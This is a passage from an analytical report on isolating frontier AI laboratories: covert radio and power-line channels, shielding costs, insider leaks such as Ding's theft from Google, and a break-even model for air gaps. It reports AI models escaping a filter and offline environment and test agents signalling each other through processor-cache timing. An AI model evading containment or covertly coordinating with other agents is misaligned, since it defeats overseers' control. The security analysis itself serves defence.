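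The lack of known cases is moderately reassuring. Investigators took apart the malware in many of the USB attacks and would probably have recognized code for signalling by radio or sound. But these attackers could use USB drives, which was easier. If a laboratory removes its USB ports and never lets a disk out, a covert channel becomes more attractive, especially for something as short as a key. A signal also leaves no infected drive for investigators to find.

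### Distance and simple precautions

Distance is the simplest defense. In Guri's memory tests, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of about 1,000 between half a meter and seven meters. The full title of *COVID-bit* (2022) includes the advice to keep at least two meters away. A large campus can keep the public much farther away, so the receiver would usually have to be inside the building.

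The SL5 rule against wireless devices is therefore important, because it keeps out the phones and watches that an attacker might turn into receivers. Guri warns that such bans are hard to enforce. A laboratory can back them up at little cost by removing speakers and microphones from terminals, covering indicator lights and keeping isolated computers more than 40 centimeters from connected ones.

Monitoring for suspicious signals is less dependable. Guri found that software watching for unusual memory use raised many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes constantly use memory. He also considered disrupting the signal with random memory accesses, but this slows legitimate work, which would be expensive on a training cluster.

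### Shielding and filtered power on a campus

Metal blocks radio waves very effectively. MIRI calculates that at the frequency BitJabber used, a one-millimeter sheet of steel is about 140 times as thick as the layer that radio waves penetrate easily. The waves leak out through the openings for doors, air, cables and cooling water.

Those openings make it hard to shield an AI rack. ETS-Lindgren (2026) sells a shielded rack that weakens signals by up to 80 decibels, or 100 million times. This is short of the SL5 draft's 100 decibels, and the 20-decibel gap lets through 100 times as much power. ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026) describes another shielded rack, which takes 120 volts at 30 amps, or 3.6 kilowatts. According to ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, the densest racks have gone from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred. Even 120 kilowatts is 33 times what that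 shielded rack can supply, and almost all of the power turns into heat that has to leave through the shield.

A laboratory could instead build one enclosure around a group of racks or a whole hall. Fewer walls would then need openings, but malware inside could signal freely between the racks. Power cables would also need filters wherever they cross the shield, or they would carry signals through it. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, describes filters for currents from 16 to 4,800 amps, the largest for a building's main supply. A campus with 1,400 racks that each use 120 kilowatts would need 168 megawatts for the racks alone. At 415 volts, that would take about 50 three-phase supplies of 4,800 amps, each with its own filters.

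A filter on a power cable has to let the power through, so it also passes some slow signals. MIRI calculates that the 64 filtered cables feeding eight racks could in theory carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second in total. At the higher rate, sending compressed weights would take about 32 hours. The attacker would need to read every cable separately, and nobody has demonstrated anything close to this rate with software alone. MIRI proposes adding electrical noise that only the defender can subtract, which would leave the attacker tens of bits per second on each cable.

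MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. At that rate, a campus with 1,400 racks at $4 million each would spend $6 million to $26 million on these measures, on top of $5.6 billion for the racks. By this estimate, money would not be a serious obstacle.

The estimate is probably low for an SL5 facility. It comes from a three-week research project, assumes mass production, and leaves out guards and inspections. MIRI's design also tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because it aims to expose secret training rather than keep secrets. Government-grade protection costs more. SANS, a security training company, describes TEMPEST certification for private companies as "extremely expensive" and mentions a cheaper, less secure alternative called ZONE. Guri also calls shielding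 too costly for wide use, although he is writing about ordinary computers, which cost far less than an AI rack.

### How much shielding is enough

In the *Open Questions* section of their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave unresolved whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification or only a reduced one, and whether weight enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. The answers could change the design of a whole campus, so a laboratory that wants to start construction early has to guess what will be required.

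How much a laboratory must weaken escaping signals depends on what it wants to protect. MIRI calculates that to limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be 62 decibels weaker than the noise. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take centuries to leak, or 16 years if the thief compressed it. For a 256-bit key to take a year, the signal would have to be another 81 decibels weaker, a factor of more than 100 million. These are theoretical limits, and a real receiver would lose the signal well before it became that weak, but they show how much harder it is to protect something small.

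Thiergart and colleagues let a laboratory choose among the construction rules according to the threat, but they put theft of weights and theft of cryptographic keys in the same category. Covert channels pose very different threats to the two. A reduced shielding standard could be enough for the weights if the laboratory protects its keys another way.

### Keeping keys away from malware

Encrypting the stored weights protects a stolen disk only while the key stays secret, and it doesn't stop malware from signalling. A laboratory that sends encrypted disks by courier and keeps the keys behind an air gap could lose the weights if a courier steals a disk and malware behind the air gap transmits the key. Changing the key afterwards wouldn't help, because the old key would still decrypt the stolen copy.

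The best defense is to generate keys inside a chip that never releases them, so that malware on the host computer has no key to send. The SL5 draft requires secure key storage in its accelerators partly for this reason. Such chips would make a quarter-second radio signal much less dangerous, even without extra shielding. They wouldn't protect a password typed at a terminal or a ten-page description of a training method, since malware on the terminal can read both.

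## Which threats remain, and whether isolation is worth its cost

An air gap removes the network routes that remote attackers use, but an employee or a burglar could still steal the model, and attackers could still take it from the data centers that serve customers. Isolation also delays research, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough theft to justify the delay.

### Nine threats and four degrees of isolation

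The table covers the same four degrees of isolation as the first section, from filtering outgoing traffic to disconnecting even the staff's workstations. The ratings don't account for the guards, vetting and upload limits that a laboratory would probably add. "Slowed" covers anything from a nuisance to a serious obstacle. An offline environment restricts only the model, so it has no effect on the first eight threats.

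| Threat | Filtered egress | Offline environment | Isolated cluster | Full air gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Stopped | A filter hampers an intruder's communications, and an isolated cluster forces them to go through a researcher's laptop. A full air gap ends live access, though malware can still arrive on a disk. |
| Bulk theft over the network | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Stopped | The thief needs an approved destination or the staff's gateway, and a full air gap leaves neither. |
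| Insiders | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Filters and gateways make uploading harder, and behind a full air gap an employee has to carry the data out. |
| Tampered hardware | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Each barrier makes it harder for a hidden device to contact its makers, but the device can still corrupt calculations. |
| Poisoned data | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed | The data comes in through approved channels, though a full air gap makes it harder to send the model a trigger. |
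| Physical entry | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Only walls, locks and guards keep a burglar out. |
| Theft from serving sites | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | The copies on those sites are outside the isolated network. |
| Methods in people's heads | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Employees take what they know home and to their next job. |
| A model acting on outside systems | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Stopped | OpenAI's models got past both a filter and an offline environment in 2026. An isolated cluster still has a gateway, while a full air gap leaves the model no outside system to reach. |

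OpenAI's offline environment therefore helps with only one of the nine threats, the one OpenAI built it for. Cutting off the internet also doesn't isolate AI agents from each other. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages by changing data in a processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and timing how long the data took to load.

Physical attack is a growing worry. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. The survey measures concern rather than attacks, but RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. An air gap could make physical attacks more likely, because an attacker who can't get in over the network has more reason to break in or recruit an employee.

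Isolation does not protect a laboratory from chips that were tampered with before they arrived. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. They want laboratories to inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. Suppliers can also do harm by delaying deliveries. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that warned China could delay replacement parts after an attack on a data center. The report also expected longer waits for Chinese-made generators and transformers, which isolated data centers also need.

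RAND has become more optimistic about protecting finished models. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. These facilities would run models but not train them, and data diodes would control what passes between their separate parts. They would need fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a public chatbot and a worse one for a training cluster, where researchers change the code every day.

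RAND has also extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, and lists 44 ways to attack them. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said such secrets are much harder to protect than weights because some are a couple of lines of code.

### Leaks from isolated networks

RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Three well-known leaks from US classified networks show how much one person can take without any outsider breaking in.

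Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010, many of them from SIPRNet. Her terminal could write CDs, and by her own account she copied files onto a disc labeled as a Lady Gaga album. Investigators learned of the leak because she described it online to a hacker, who reported her.

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii and had a system administrator's access. In 2013 he gave journalists thousands of secret documents. US officials estimated that he took about 1.5 million, but nobody has publicly established the number. Administrators are especially dangerous because their work requires access to other people's files, and they may be able to change the logs. After the leak, the agency required two people for some of this work.

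Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. Starting in 2022, he typed up classified reports for friends on Discord, and later posted photographs of printed documents. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and warned him, but that some hadn't passed on everything they knew.

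A laboratory could block Manning's method by removing disc drives and USB ports from its terminals. Teixeira's method would be useless for stealing weights, since a one-terabyte model printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages, but it would work very well for stealing a training method that fits on ten pages. Cameras, limits on printing, and supervisors who report what they see would help prevent this. According to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, workplace conflicts and a pattern of disgruntled behavior often come before some kinds of insider crime, and Teixeira's supervisors had an even clearer warning.

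### The theft of Google's designs

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened on a connected network. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of this material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. It covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Meanwhile, Ding discussed a senior job at a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

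According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid Google's automatic checks. Google discovered these uploads only after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern scanned Ding's badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office.

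A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. According to Mint, the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

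A full air gap would have blocked Ding's uploads, and the entrance checks in the SL5 draft, which require more than a badge, would probably have defeated the trick with the intern. But a limit on outgoing data would have done little. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages contain about six megabytes of text, which could be sent out in 15 hours even at RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour. Ding could also have remembered the main ideas without copying anything.

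Thiergart and colleagues would require employees with sensitive access to report foreign contacts and would restrict second jobs. These rules fit Ding's case closely, but they depend on employees answering honestly, and prosecutors said he hid both companies from Google. The law may not deter insiders like Ding much either. His sentence was a day short of 12 months, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was only zero to six months. Teixeira's sentence was far longer because he had leaked classified defense information.

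### Preparing, refusing and doing less

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to prepare now, so that they can switch isolation on within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to plan, and companies are spending heavily on both. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving toward SL3. She doesn't want them to copy the government's methods unchanged, because she thinks extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much and clearances would take too long. She also wants laboratories to treat AI models as possible insider threats. She thinks no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but strong containment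 could give people time to find better solutions.

The difficulty with this plan is knowing when to switch. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A laboratory that waits for signs of an attack might isolate only after a thief has copied the weights, and it might bring the thief's malware into the isolated network with its own code. The plan would work better if the laboratory committed in advance to isolating once its models reached a set level of capability.

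InfoCom reports that Steven Adler and others doubt a company acting alone would gain enough security to justify the burden. They are probably right when several laboratories have similar models and a thief can steal from the least careful one. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. A government could also make the burden easier to justify for every company. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level.

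Some security practitioners accept that defending against a leading state requires real isolation, but they expect companies to refuse it. In their experience, organizations ask for a high level of assurance, reject the measures it requires, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. They also doubt that even RAND's full list of measures would protect a model for two years from a state that made stealing it a top priority. A company could also enforce its security rules perfectly and still be vulnerable because the rules were wrong.

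One reply to the skeptics is that companies have already accepted some costly restrictions. OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days in September 2026 to improve containment, but it left its data centers connected, so the example also partly supports the skeptics. Their doubt about two years of protection is a weaker argument against isolation, because a defense can be useful without being perfect. Thiergart argues that laboratories can at least make attacks much more expensive.

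Supporters of partial isolation would limit how fast data can leave and keep the weights in a small enclave, while researchers stay online. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed upload limits, and Anthropic has reportedly adopted such limits. Because weights are large, a single hardware limit could prevent much of the theft at a fraction of the cost of an air gap. But it would not protect secrets that fit in small files, like the ones Ding took.

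### A break-even calculation

Isolation pays if the fall in the chance of theft, multiplied by the loss from a theft, is greater than the cost of isolation:

Δp × L > C

Δp is the fall in the chance of theft, L is the loss and C is the cost. No laboratory has published these figures, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a laboratory's model is 10 months ahead of the best one a thief could otherwise get, and each month of that lead is worth $2 billion. A theft would cost the laboratory $20 billion. If isolation delays the model by 1.5 months, near the low end of the earlier estimates, the delay costs $3 billion. Buildings, vetting and extra staff cost another $1 billion. To justify this $4 billion, isolation would have to lower the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 30 percent to 10 percent.

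| Situation | Loss from a theft | Cost of isolation | Fall in the chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-month lead, isolating alone | $20 billion | $4 billion | 20 points |
| 20-month lead, isolating alone | $40 billion | $4 billion | 10 points |
| 3-month lead, isolating alone | $6 billion | $4 billion | 67 points |
| 3-month lead, rivals isolate too | $20 billion | $1.75 billion | 9 points |
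| 10-month lead, government pays for facilities and staff | $20 billion | $3 billion | 15 points |
| 3-month lead, government pays for facilities and staff | $6 billion | $3 billion | 50 points |
| 10-month lead, five-month delay | $20 billion | $11 billion | 55 points |

Whether isolation is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the laboratory is. If a competitor without an air gap is only three months behind, a thief who fails at the first laboratory can steal the competitor's model instead. Isolation then protects only a three-month lead, and to be worthwhile it would have to reduce the chance of theft by 67 percentage points, which is implausible.

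If the competitors isolate too, the thief has to use the best model its own country can make, which is assumed in the table to be 10 months behind. Delay also costs less, $0.5 billion a month instead of $2 billion, because the other laboratories slow down. The total cost drops to $1.75 billion. This case is rather favorable to isolation, since laboratories in the thief's country might keep working at full speed and catch up.

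Government money helps less than a common rule because it can pay for buildings but can't restore lost months. If a laboratory had a three-month lead and isolation cut the chance of theft by 20 points, isolation would save it only $1.2 billion, so the government would have to cover the other $2.8 billion of the $4 billion cost. The government may still have good reason to do so, because a company counts only its own losses. If a theft from the laboratory with the 10-month lead also caused others $30 billion of harm, isolation would be worthwhile for society even if it cut the chance of theft by only eight points.

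Thiergart's argument about sabotage favors isolation when leads are short. She expects countries to have more reason to sabotage each other's models when they are nearly level, and thinks the victim might never catch up. To cover the $2.8 billion shortfall in the three-month case, isolation would have to lower the chance of a $28 billion act of sabotage by ten percentage points. That seems a lot to expect, since one infected disk can be enough to breach an air gap.

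Isolation is also harder to justify if the laboratory sells access to the model. Suppose it later sends the weights to 20 connected sites with a combined 18 percent chance of theft in a year, as in the earlier example. Cutting the chance of theft during development by 20 percentage points then lowers the overall chance by only about 16 points, which is no longer enough to justify isolation in the first case in the table.

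### Comparing a full air gap with partial isolation

The calculation so far compares a full air gap with no added isolation. A laboratory could instead limit uploads and put its weights in a small enclave. Suppose this delays the model by about a week, which costs $0.5 billion, and requires $0.3 billion of equipment. If it lowers the chance of theft by 12 percentage points, a laboratory with a 10-month lead gains an expected $2.4 billion at a total cost of $0.8 billion.

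A full air gap would then lower the chance by only another eight percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.6 billion but costs a further $3.2 billion, so the laboratory should stop at partial isolation. The extra protection would be worth more than it costs only with a lead longer than 20 months.

The enclave could easily cost more than this, because researchers can't write or debug code inside it. If the enclave delayed the model by a month, partial isolation would cost $2.3 billion and would barely be worth it. A simple upload limit might then be the better choice, even though it stops fewer attacks.

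Partial isolation is compatible with the SL5 Task Force's plan. A laboratory could limit uploads now while building its new offices and data centers to the stricter rules. It could disconnect its staff later if its lead grows or its rivals agree to do the same.
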